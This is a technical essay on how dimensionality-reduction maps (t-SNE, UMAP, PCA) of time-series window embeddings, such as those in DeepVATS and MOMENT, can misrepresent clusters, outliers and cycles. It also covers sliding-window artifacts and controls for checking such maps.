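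Gao and colleagues draw the narrowest conclusion. CAPS produces two embeddings for each window, one meant to describe the window's normal structure and the other its anomaly. In their UMAP plots, normal and anomalous windows overlap in the structure embedding, while simulated anomalies of different types form groups in the anomaly embedding. They call this qualitative evidence and write that the projections "do not by themselves establish" that the two embeddings are independent.

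They also tested two changes to the design. Removing the training step that combines the structure of a normal window with the anomaly of its counterpart lowered the average VUS-PR from 46.8 to 43.1. Adding anomalies generated for one window to a different one lowered it to 41.3. The training step and the matching of anomalies to windows therefore both improve detection, but a higher detection score does not prove that the embeddings are independent either.

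## Why clusters and outliers on a projection can mislead

Bergam and colleagues proved that a reader cannot always tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered or how extreme an outlier is. A wide gap on the plot is therefore not safe evidence of a wide gap in the latent space.

### Different data, same plot

Adding a constant C to every squared distance in the latent space does not change a t-SNE map. Each exponential in the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's affinities is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. The affinities stay the same, so the same σ_i still gives the chosen perplexity.

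If two clusters have a squared distance of 1 between windows in the same cluster and 4 between windows in different clusters, then windows in different clusters are twice as far apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, a ratio of about 1.015. The windows are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

Such a dataset always exists. One way to build it is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two coordinates, which adds exactly C to their squared distance. For 1,393 windows an exact version needs 1,392 dimensions, far more than the 128 of a DeepVATS embedding. But independent noise of equal strength in each of 128 dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, give or take 12%, and in 2,000 dimensions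 the variation is about 3%. t-SNE can therefore find clusters through a lot of noise, which Bergam and colleagues accept may be useful, but the plot doesn't show how much noise there was.

They measure the strength of a clustering with the *silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

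(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that points are closer to another cluster than to their own. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.015 when we add 100.

By the general theorem, for any dataset with a silhouette score and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset with ε times the score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two plots were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours in both datasets. The plot correctly shows which cells are most alike, but not how much more alike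 they are than other pairs.

Any map that t-SNE can produce could also have come from a dataset whose points are all nearly the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1% in different ways, and got very different plots.

Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact cancellation because PCA discards some of the extra dimensions, but the problem remains. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores after PCA.

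### Why t-SNE keeps outliers close

t-SNE first scales each point's affinities to the other points so that they add up to 1, then combines the affinities in both directions for each pair. In a dataset of n points, even the most remote point therefore has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n), which is half the average of 1/n.

On the map, a dot's total share of the affinities has no such minimum and falls roughly with the square of its distance from the other dots. If the others form a wide cloud and the outlier is ten cloud-widths away, its share is at most about 1/(100n), a fiftieth of its minimum in the data. The attraction on the dot then exceeds the repulsion and pulls it back towards the cloud.

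Bergam and colleagues define an *outlier number* as the width of the widest straight, empty strip that separates one dot from all the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest. The diameter is the largest distance between any two of those remaining dots, or 1 if that distance is less than 1. On a stable t-SNE map, where the forces on every dot balance, the outlier number cannot exceed about 3.27 when there are many dots, whatever the data.

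The bound alone would not hide an outlier, since a dot three widths away from all the others is easy to see. In the experiments, however, this distance seldom exceeded 0.2 widths on a t-SNE map, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other dots.

### Frauds, an added point and news articles

Bergam and colleagues tested PCA and t-SNE on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, sampled from a dataset of 284,807 that included 492 frauds. Each transaction had 30 numeric features. In those 30 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate each fraud from all the ordinary transactions. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

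PCA does well here because the frauds lie far out in directions where the data vary a lot. It can miss an outlier in any other direction, such as the day in the previous section when ten drivers switched car parks. PCA also works less well with large numbers of outliers. When Bergam and colleagues added as many as 100 to two artificial clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA map, while t-SNE showed them as part of the clusters.

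The second test used 400 points drawn from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. Adding a single point at the mean of the data made the clusters disappear from the t-SNE plot but hardly changed the PCA plot. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

One point can do this because, in many dimensions, two random points from the same cluster are almost always about the same distance apart. If the clusters are not too far apart, the centre of the data is only about 0.7 times that distance from each point, so a point added there is the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. Each point then has a large share of its affinity with the added point and less with the points in its own cluster. The effect is stronger at low perplexity. Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible, one added point can make a dataset with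 a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with a score of 0.

A long recording could contain a point at the centre of the raw windows. For example, a window that is all gap lies there if the software fills gaps with the average reading. But windows of a time series probably vary in far fewer than 2,000 independent ways, so such a point should do less damage than it would in data with 2,000 independent dimensions.

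The third test used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into lists of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues first added 220 points designed to connect the topics, each the average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. This halved the map's silhouette score, measured against the true topics. They then replaced these points with 1,100 distant outliers, which made up a third of the points on the map. t-SNE placed the outliers in the clusters, which were as clear as before.

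The points added in the second and third tests were deliberate attacks, so these tests show what can go wrong but not how often. The fraud result is more worrying for anomaly detection because those outliers were real.

### How far this applies to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues' proofs do not cover UMAP, and they call their experiments with it preliminary. UMAP plotted the blood cells and their impostor with nearly the same clusters, but in different positions. It was as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than in t-SNE, although adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE placed them at the edge.

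UMAP can also build the same network from strong and weak clusters, partly because its formula subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour. Adding the same amount to every distance therefore leaves the link weights unchanged, and t-SNE has the same property for squared distances. In UMAP, distances of 1 and 2 could become 101 and 102 without changing any link.

UMAP has no known equivalent of the 3.27 bound, and no guarantee in the other direction either. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), which analyses what UMAP's program actually minimises, warns that its analysis establishes no guarantees of faithfulness and that users should validate by experiment anything they find on a map.

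### When clusters survive

The best-known guarantee for t-SNE is Linderman and Steinerberger's proof that its early phase contracts each well-separated cluster into a small ball. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the total number of points and m is the number in the cluster. The step size and early exaggeration factor must also suit n, as the usual settings do up to about 20,000 points. The result is informative only if each point's affinities with points in other clusters add up to very little.

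These conditions all concern affinities, not distances. The impostor has the same affinities as the original, so the guarantee covers it too. "Well-separated" in this theorem can therefore describe points whose distances differ by only 2%. The theorem guarantees that clusters in the affinities will appear on the map, which is consistent with the other result, that clusters on the map need not be far apart in the data.

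Real data often don't meet the conditions of the guarantee. Bergam and colleagues cite a study of well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE did not show faithfully even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets also violated the assumptions of a later version of the guarantee.

### The dispute over exploration

Biologists have argued most about these maps, because they use them to plot single cells, whose original data have one coordinate for the activity of each gene. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call the maps "counter-productive" for exploring such data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection, using the *Jaccard distance*, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of cells in either list. The average distance was above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours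 are the same. They also calculate that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

Adding new points to an old map can also mislead. In another of their tests, they projected uniformly distributed random points onto an existing UMAP map of cells, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

Chari and Pachter also trained an autoencoder to draw any dataset in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of quality, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added four other measures. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of the same type as the cell, compared with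 less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept between 15% and 40% of a cell's nearest neighbours from the original data, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%. The cell types came from clustering algorithms, which could have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions.

They also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances between thousands of gene measurements are too noisy to be worth preserving, but one would also expect it if t-SNE exaggerates clusters. The additive property fits both explanations, because the constant that t-SNE ignores could be noise or a real similarity between the types, and the plot looks the same either way.

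The strongest general defence of these maps is *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers, including the creator of UMAP and the lead developer of openTSNE. They compare the maps to microscopes, which reveal things nobody thought to look for. Their own maps had exposed duplicated samples in datasets and a group of retracted papers among millions of abstracts. They add that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices, and arguably distort more, since they force every point into a category.

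They nevertheless say that nobody should run further calculations on a two-dimensional map or use one to support a definite claim about the data, and that every pattern needs an independent test. DeepVATS breaks the first rule by running HDBSCAN on its map and colouring the clusters it finds. Chari and Pachter also object to calculating on the maps, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a distorted picture is a good place to start.

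De Bodt and colleagues give two examples of distortion. In a dataset of 20,300 cells from growing brain tissue, age varied continuously, but UMAP and especially t-SNE drew separate clusters and lost the progression. In genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents can appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A machine that wears out gradually could likewise appear to jump between a few distinct states.

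Researchers do not always follow such advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, reports that they often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to find them, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

Exploring data through projections seems easier to justify for time series than for cells, because the analyst can check any visible cluster on the line chart. That check would miss an anomaly that is not visible in the projection, as happened with the frauds in t-SNE.

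### A limit on any flat map

A better method than t-SNE or UMAP might avoid some of these faults, but not all. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions any method needs to keep neighbours close and other points apart. They treat the data as a network that links neighbouring points. A map preserves the network at level α if, for some distance r, all linked points are less than r apart and all unlinked points are at least αr apart. At α = 1, linking every two points less than r apart on the map recovers the network.

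A flat projection cannot always keep neighbours together and non-neighbours apart. Suppose one window has six neighbours within a distance r, and all six are more than r from one another. A flat page has room for only five such dots around the central one, while a latent space of 128 dimensions has room for more than a hundred. Bergam and colleagues created an extreme case by adding one point to their 400, so that hundreds of points had the centre as their nearest neighbour and were all further from one another.

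Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all networks of n points, the number of dimensions needed to preserve each point's neighbours grows in proportion to log n. If every point has the same fixed number of neighbours, the requirement is only slightly weaker. Pronounced clusters do not generally help, because a map can show the clusters correctly and still scramble the neighbours within them. This explains how Chari and Pachter could find that most exact neighbours were lost while Lause and colleagues found the cell types intact.

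Snoeck and colleagues conclude that flat maps are bound to misrepresent some neighbourhoods, but their formulas set much weaker limits for datasets of ordinary size. With 10,000 points, 16 neighbours each and α = 1, the formula for a typical network gives a minimum of 1.6 dimensions, and a flat map has two. The true minimum may be higher than this lower bound, but the theorem does not show whether it is. Snoeck and colleagues also leave open what share of neighbourhoods a map of fixed dimension can preserve.

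The theorem covers almost all possible networks, but networks built from real data are not a random sample of these. Rings and chains are easy to draw in two dimensions. A recording that repeats one daily cycle should give something close to a ring, so its map may be far more faithful than the theorem suggests. A recording with many kinds of behaviour and many ways of moving between them is harder to map faithfully.

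### Checking a map

The most common checks compare neighbours on the map with neighbours in the latent space. *Trustworthiness* penalises false neighbours, points that are close on the map but not in the data. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formula

T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (r(i,j) − k),

where the sum covers every point i and every j that is among i's k nearest neighbours on the map but not in the latent space. The rank r(i,j) is 1 if j is the closest point to i in the latent space, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. *Continuity* uses the same formula for missing neighbours, which are close in the latent space but not on the map, with their ranks on the map. Both scores are at most 1.

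A map can have a high trustworthiness score even when it shows the wrong neighbours. Suppose it shows 5,000 windows and we set k = 10. If the ten dots nearest to each window are really its 11th to 20th nearest neighbours, none of them is correct, but trustworthiness is still 0.999. This is because the formula compares errors with the worst possible case, in which the nearest dots are the most distant windows in the data.

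Both scores are also averages over all points, so a few badly placed outliers barely change them. If all the neighbours of the 50 frauds among 5,050 transactions were as wrong as possible, those errors would lower trustworthiness by only 0.01.

Trustworthiness and continuity use only ranks, so they also ignore how far apart points are. On the PCA map of the five windows A to E, from the section on projection methods, every rank matches the latent space, so both scores are perfect even though C and D lie on top of each other. Adding a constant to all squared distances does not change their order, so an impostor dataset gets the same scores as the original, and neither measure can detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe.

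Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, deliberately made misleading maps that score well on quality metrics. They conclude that a low score usually means a poor map, but a high score does not guarantee a good one. Telea (2025), in *What is a good projection*, shows that altering a t-SNE map of a sensor dataset lowered trustworthiness only from 0.99 to 0.98 and continuity from 0.99 to 0.97, but lowered the Jaccard overlap between neighbours on the map and in the data from 0.37 to 0.13. The overlap is the strictest of these measures, but it counts a near miss as heavily as a gross error, and it is hard to say what value is typical of a good map. De Bodt and colleagues note that the best achievable score for a dataset is usually unknown, so it is often unclear whether a map is good enough.

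Redrawing the map with different random seeds, perplexities or values of *n_neighbors* exposes accidents of the starting positions, such as a line that t-SNE has broken into tangled pieces. It cannot expose weak clusters, because a dataset with weak clusters can have the same possible t-SNE maps as a strongly clustered one at every perplexity. Agreement among twenty t-SNE plots is good evidence about the affinities but doesn't show how large the gap between clusters is. Adding a PCA map helps more because PCA has different faults. A point far from the others on a PCA map is also far from them in the latent space.

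A cluster may be missing from a projection because of the similarities computed between windows or because of how the dots were laid out. *Why Can't I See My Clusters* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) examines these two stages separately, because ordinary quality measures do not explain why an expected cluster does not appear. If t-SNE's affinities do not link the windows of a cluster to one another, rearranging the dots will not bring them together.

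Analysts can check a gap or an outlier most directly in the embeddings. For a cluster, they can compute the silhouette score in the latent space, where the two versions of the earlier example score 0.5 and 0.015. For outliers, they can compute each window's distance to its nearest neighbours in the latent space and colour the dots by that distance. An outlier that t-SNE had hidden inside a cluster would then stand out by its colour. If the windows overlap, the neighbours should come from other parts of the recording, because adjacent windows are nearly identical.

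Latent distances can mislead as well. If much of the embedding is noise, a low silhouette score may hide a real difference between two states, a point Lause and colleagues make about genes. Clusters found by an algorithm also tend to score well because the algorithm looked for tight groups, so the labels used for scoring should come from another source, such as a maintenance log. None of the checks in this section would flag the day when ten drivers switched car parks, because the encoder had already discarded the difference.

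## Patterns that come from the sliding window and not from the model

Raw windows can form loops, threads and clusters before any network processes them. Some of these patterns come from real cycles in the data, but others also appear in random data. A projection that shows them is therefore not evidence that the encoder has learned anything.

### Derivation: why a cycle draws a loop

Suppose a count follows a perfect sine wave with a period of P steps, so that x(t) = sin(at) with a = 2π/P. The window that starts at step t has w entries, which we number from j = 0 to w − 1. By the addition formula for sines, entry j is

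sin(a(t + j)) = sin(at)·cos(aj) + cos(at)·sin(aj).

The w values cos(aj) are the same for every window, and so are the w values sin(aj). Each window is a weighted sum of these two fixed lists, and only the weights, sin(at) and cos(at), depend on when the window starts. All the windows therefore lie in one plane. Because sin²(at) + cos²(at) = 1, they trace an ellipse in that plane, once per period.

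If the window covers exactly one period, the ellipse is a circle of radius √(w/2). With half-hourly readings and one-day windows, as at Vilanova, a sine wave of height 1 gives a radius of 4.9. Windows that start half an hour apart are 0.64 apart on this circle, and those that start 12 hours apart are 9.8 apart.

Real daily curves are not sine waves, but the windows of any series that repeats exactly with period P trace a closed path, because the window starting at t + P contains the same readings as the one starting at t. An encoder gives identical windows identical embeddings, so the path through the latent space closes too. This holds for any encoder weights, even random ones, although the path might then be crumpled or cross itself.

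Raw windows of a daily cycle already form a loop, so the ellipse on Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues' parking map shows only that the encoder and UMAP kept that loop. They take the ellipse as a sign that the model has detected the cycles in the data, which is a stronger claim than it supports.

A loop can form even when the series has no cycle. If a flat series contains a single bump, all the windows without the bump are identical and share one point. The raw path leaves that point when the bump enters the window and returns when the bump has passed through. With 48-step windows, a bump five steps long produces a closed loop of 52 windows.

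### Derivation: why averaging over a whole cycle removes the loop

DeepVATS averages each feature over the window. In a convolutional encoder, a feature at a position well inside the window depends only on the readings around that position. We can therefore write its value as g(t + j), where t + j is the time step in the original series. If the series repeats every P steps, so does g. For a window of exactly P steps, the average is

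z(t) = (g(t) + g(t + 1) + … + g(t + P − 1)) / P.

Moving the window forward by one step drops g(t) and adds g(t + P), which has the same value. The average stays the same, so every window gets the same embedding and the loop shrinks to a point.

Other window lengths shrink the loop partly. If a feature is itself a sine wave of period P, averaging over w steps multiplies its height by

r(w) = |sin(πw/P)| / (w·sin(π/P)).

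For a daily cycle with a reading every 20 minutes, P is 72. The factor is 0.64 for windows of 36 steps, 0.30 for 54, 0.12 for 64 and 0 for 72.

The cancellation is only approximate because filters near the window's edges extend into the padding, so the features there depend on where in the cycle the window starts. The encoder's receptive field of 235 steps is longer than any of these windows, so the padding can affect every position. UMAP may also draw a small remaining loop at full size, since it scales distances separately around each point.

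Averaging over one period can be useful because it puts windows from all ordinary days in nearly the same place, whatever hour they start. But the absence of a loop at that window length does not mean that the series has no cycle.

### Why neighbouring windows form threads

On a connected scatter plot, successive windows usually lie close together, so the path looks smooth. Ali, Borgo and Jones (2021), in *Concurrent time-series selections using deep learning and dimension reduction*, explain that with a stride of one step, each window is very similar to the one before it. They also warn that a stride about as long as the patterns of interest makes clusters harder to separate.

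Their explanation holds for series that change slowly, but not for all series. Two successive 48-step windows share 47 readings, but each shared reading is one position earlier in the second window, so the distance between the windows compares each reading with the next one in time. If every reading is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, successive windows are about √96, or 9.8, apart, as far as any other two windows.

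When the encoder averages its features over the window, overlap alone is enough to produce a thread. Suppose a feature responds to each reading separately and the readings are independent noise. Moving the window by one step replaces only one of the 48 values in the average, so successive averages are typically a seventh as far apart as the averages of two windows that do not overlap. The averages therefore follow a smooth path even though the readings are independent.

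A random walk produces threads without any averaging. Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, prove that for steps with variance 1, the expected squared distance between two windows of length w is w times the number of steps between their starts. Windows close in time are therefore close in space, even if no pattern ever recurs.

Threads of overlapping windows also affect t-SNE and UMAP, which build their maps from lists of near neighbours. At a stride of 1, if the series changes slowly, a window's listed neighbours can all be the windows just before and after it. The map then mostly shows the order of the windows in time, and two similar days a month apart may have no link between them. Using a longer stride or excluding overlapping windows from the lists removes many of these near-copies.

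The stride can also create a false cycle. Suppose we cut Vilanova's three months into raw one-day windows with a stride of 47. Each window starts half an hour earlier in the day than the last, so the path goes slowly backwards around the daily loop, as a wheel can seem to do on film. One round takes 47 days, and an analyst might look for the cause of a 47-day rhythm that does not exist. A stride of 48 would put every ordinary working day at the same point.

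### Clusters of overlapping windows

An analyst who finds a group of windows may want to average them to get a typical curve. The *k-means* algorithm does both by dividing points into k groups and representing each group by its average, called its centre. In 2005, Keogh and Lin argued that applying k-means to overlapping windows is meaningless. On many series, rerunning it from a different random start gave very different centres, and they could not distinguish the centres of one series from those of another.

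Alexeev and colleagues repeated one of their experiments. They joined 30 artificial shapes of 128 steps each into one series and ran k-means with three clusters on all the windows of 128 steps. All three centres were nearly sine waves, although none of the shapes looks like one. The loop derivation accounts for this. The strongest wave in the joined series has a period of 128 steps, the same as the window length, so the windows lie close to a circle. Each centre is the average of the windows in part of that circle, so it lies close to the circle's plane, where every point is a sine wave. A circle has no natural division into three, so the result depends on where k-means starts. Idé (2006), in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, had already shown mathematically how the centres become sine waves.

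When windows are short compared with the changes in the series, k-means fails in a different way. The centres tend to be flat, and the algorithm sorts windows only by level. Alexeev and colleagues clustered 100-day windows of Apple's log share price over 42 years, and all ten centres were almost constant.

When windows are a large fraction of the series, the clusters are often just stretches of time. For a random walk, Alexeev and colleagues prove that equal, consecutive intervals minimise the expected value of the k-means objective, so an analyst could predict such clusters without seeing the data. If three clusters are the first, middle and last thirds of a recording, they are weak evidence that the system passed through three states.

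One reply to Keogh and Lin was to change the algorithm. In *Density-based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences*, Denton looks for shapes that occur unusually often compared with a random walk and ignores the remaining windows. The comparison matters because rescaling each window to the same mean and spread makes some shapes much more common than others, even in random data.

Denton cut each series in half and found the cluster centres of each half. He then divided the distance between the two sets of centres by their distance from the centres of another series, so a low ratio means the centres are specific to their own series. Over pairs of four real series, the average ratio was 0.72 for k-means and 0.19 for Denton's method. The random-walk comparison accounts for little of this improvement, because ordinary density-based clustering scored 0.39 and recognising shifted copies of the same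 shape lowered the ratio to 0.23.

Denton tested the method only on series whose clusters were denser than those in random data. This excluded the Standard and Poor's 500 stock index, which the algorithm could not distinguish from a random walk. The method also lists every possible random walk of the window's length, with each step up or down by 1. There are 128 such walks for Denton's windows of eight readings, but about 140 trillion for windows of 48.

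Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues (2011), in *Time Series Epenthesis*, argue that no method can work if it has to put every window in a cluster. As an example, they took a sentence containing three versions of the name David and three of Peter, all five letters long, removed the spaces, and clustered every five-letter window. This found the group *davud*, *dovid*, *david*, but also the equally tight but meaningless group *nofpe*, *nedpe*, *andpe*. Their own method accepts a cluster only if storing its members as differences from a shared pattern takes less space than storing them separately, and it leaves the rest of the series unclustered. They also tested the most cited earlier fix, which gave wrong results on a fairly simple problem even after its developers had tuned it.

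This dispute concerns the average curves of raw windows, so it does not show that groups on a latent-space map are meaningless. HDBSCAN, which colours groups on the DeepVATS map, is closer to Denton's approach than to k-means because it can leave isolated points out. However, overlap creates many near-copies of each window, so a group can be dense merely because the series changed slowly there. Averaging the windows of a group also blurs any event that occurs at a different position in each one. An analyst who wants a typical curve should align the windows before averaging them, or pick one window as an example.

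### Waves that PCA finds in smooth data

Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can produce oscillations from data that contain none, and Dyer and Kording (2023) explain the result for neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. If signals change smoothly, or are copies of one signal shifted in time, the directions that PCA finds look like waves. Dyer and Kording point out that very different datasets can produce similar waves, so one can infer little from the waves about what generated the data.

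If a series has the same statistical properties throughout, the covariance between two positions in a sliding window depends only on how far apart they are. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then close to sine and cosine waves, and in smooth data the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. As a result, the first principal component roughly measures the window's level and the second its slope.

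When level is plotted against slope, any smooth series that goes up and down circles in one direction, even if its movements are random. While the series rises, its slope is positive and the dot moves towards higher levels. At a peak the slope falls through zero, and the dot starts to move back. The rounds of a real cycle all take about the same time, whereas those of a random series vary in duration and size. The line chart or the time stamps of the windows can show whether the cycle is real, but the shape of the path alone often cannot.

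Slow drift produces another false pattern. *Spurious factors in data with local to unit roots*, an econometrics paper, describes how PCA of many unrelated series that resemble random walks yields common "factors" that look like cosine waves and seem to explain much of the variation. For a random walk of T steps in many dimensions, the first two coordinates on a PCA map are roughly proportional to cos(πt/T) and cos(2πt/T). Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, the dots lie close to a parabola. A comment on *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about this effect, estimates that the first coordinate alone accounts for at least 61% of the variance.

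The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* mentions that such patterns have turned up in a 1994 book on human genetics and in PCA plots of a neural network's weights during training.

The same effect may explain the parabola that Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues found when they mapped S3, their artificial series with a steady rise. They used UMAP, so the PCA calculation does not apply directly, but UMAP starts from a layout computed from the links between neighbours. If each window links mainly to those just before and after it, that starting layout consists of nearly the same two cosine waves. S3 also contains daily cycles, which would add links between different days, so this explanation is uncertain without a control.

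### What the DeepVATS window-length test can show

On S1, the artificial series with four segments, the encoder trained on window lengths from 36 to 72 steps gave clear maps throughout that range. The encoder trained only on 72-step windows gave less clear maps, and the one at 64 steps was confusing. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues also report that this fixed-length encoder, unlike the other, did not show the series' cycles as loops.

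But the fixed-length maps use only windows of 64 to 72 steps. If S1 has a reading every 20 minutes, 72 steps are exactly one day, and every wave in S1 except the weekly one completes a whole number of cycles in a day. By the averaging derivation, the daily loop should be at most 12% of its full size at these lengths. The window length could therefore explain the missing loops, at least in part. A fair comparison would use maps with the same window length and stride for both encoders.

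Differences in noise could also explain why the three blocks separate. In the formula for S1, the standard deviation of the noise is 2 in the first and third segments, 4 in the second and 3 in the fourth, and the first and third segments share a block. An encoder could produce the same three groups by capturing only how rough each window is, without representing any of the daily waves. The window-length test cannot rule this out, since the noise has the same strength at every window length.

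### Controls and what each rules out

Analysts can test most of these explanations by drawing the map again with one thing changed.

| Control | What it tests | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw windows, same projection and settings | Whether the pattern exists before encoding | Whether an encoder that shows the same pattern has learned it too |
| Untrained encoder, same layers and averaging | Whether the network's structure is enough to produce the pattern | Whether training helped with other patterns |
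| Surrogate series with the same spectrum | Whether the strengths of the waves in the series are enough to produce the pattern | Whether a loop comes from a real cycle, which the surrogate also contains |
| Random walk or other smooth noise without a cycle | Whether smoothness alone is enough | Whether the encoder learned a real cycle |
| Several window lengths and strides | Whether the pattern depends on one setting | Whether it comes from smoothness, which affects many settings |

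The first control should change only the encoder. The comparison on M-Toy also changed the projection, because it mapped the raw windows with multidimensional scaling instead of UMAP. Either the lack of an encoder or the different projection could explain why that map missed the motif, and running UMAP on the raw windows would have separated the two effects. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained encoder.

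An untrained encoder should have the same layers as the trained one, and analysts should repeat the test with several sets of random weights, because one set might preserve or hide a pattern by chance. If the parking ellipse appears with most of them, training was not needed to produce it. If the unusual hours of 25 December stand out only after training, that is evidence that training helped to separate them.

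To make a surrogate, a program splits the series into sine waves, keeps the height of each wave, shifts each by a random amount and adds them up. The surrogate has the same autocorrelation, so PCA finds almost the same directions in its raw windows. But the random shifts spread one-off events and changes of behaviour over the whole series. At Vilanova, a surrogate would keep the daily and weekly rhythms but lose Epiphany as a separate event. If the real map has an outlier and the surrogate maps do not, smoothness and regular cycles probably did not cause it.

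Surrogates are sums of many randomly shifted waves, so their values tend to follow a bell curve, whereas a car park's count cannot fall below zero and may stay flat all night. That mismatch alone could make the two maps differ. For a multivariate series, shifting matching waves by the same amount in every variable keeps the relationships between the variables, while shifting each variable separately breaks them. Comparing the two kinds of surrogate can show whether a pattern depends on those relationships.

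One surrogate is too few, because random series sometimes produce striking maps too. Before looking at the maps, the analyst should choose a measure, such as the largest distance from any window to its nearest non-overlapping neighbour in the latent space, and then compute it for the real series and 19 surrogates. If the real series is no different from the surrogates, it has a one-in-twenty chance of ranking highest. If the encoder was trained on the real series, the analyst should train a new one on each surrogate in the same way. Otherwise the surrogates may score differently merely because the encoder was not trained on them.

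## Whether a more accurate model gives a clearer picture

Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues connected MOMENT, the family of large pre-trained networks, to DeepVATS and tested whether a network that reproduces a time series more accurately also gives a clearer map of it. MOMENT reproduced the data far more accurately than DeepVATS's own small encoder, yet its maps were harder to read.

### How the study worked

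They used the small, base and large versions of MOMENT, each as released and after *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on the series they wanted to map. The five series, all from earlier tests of DeepVATS, were the artificial series S1, S2, S3 and M-Toy, and the Google searches for Kohl's. They drew the resulting 30 maps with UMAP followed by PCA, and judged by eye whether each map showed the feature its series was known to contain.

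For fine-tuning, the program hides part of each window and trains MOMENT to fill it in. A first version trained on one window length at a time and brought little improvement, perhaps because the network lost what it had learned from each length while training on the next. A second version mixed the lengths and worked better, but it takes its training data from the start of the series, which for the small model meant the first 15% of the readings. In S1, which has four consecutive segments, these readings probably all belong to the first segment, so fine-tuning could teach the model little about how the other three differ.

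### How much more accurate MOMENT was

All the losses in the study come from the Kohl's series. Fine-tuning cut the loss on hidden values by up to 22% for the small model, 10% for the base model and 4% for the large one. These gains depended most on the share of each window that the program hid. The amount of training data had little influence, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.29, although Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues link the gain to it in their conclusion.

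On windows of 17 weeks, the versions of MOMENT had a mean squared error between 0.096 and 0.107, compared with 0.368 for DeepVATS's own encoder. MOMENT's error was more than 70% lower, and the gap persisted at window lengths from 14 to 100.

Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues call this comparison "not entirely fair". The DeepVATS encoder had trained only on windows of 12 to 17 weeks, with a fixed share of values hidden. To compare the networks on the same measure, they computed the error over the whole window, including the values the networks could see. Both networks were trained only to reconstruct hidden values, so the error partly reflects how well they copy visible ones, which neither was trained to do. MOMENT also subtracts each window's mean before encoding and adds it back afterwards, so it can reproduce the window's level with almost no learning.

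On this measure, the original and fine-tuned versions of each MOMENT model differed by less than 5%. The 22% gain was the best result on a different measure. If fine-tuning barely changed how the models reproduced whole windows, it is less surprising that it barely changed the maps.

### What the maps showed

| Series | Feature to find | Clearest MOMENT map before fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
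|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Four segments | Base: the second segment apart, the others mixed | Almost none |
| S2 | Two brief disturbances | Large: both at the corner of a cluster | Large: both moved to the middle of the cluster |
| S3 | A steady rise | Large: hints of a trend, but the path still loops | Almost none |
| Kohl's | Growth, and peaks between quiet periods | Large: most quiet periods apart from the peaks, no growth | Small: slightly clearer clusters |
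| M-Toy | A pattern that occurs twice | Small: one occurrence at an edge, the other inside a cluster | Base: both easier to find; large: one easier, one harder |

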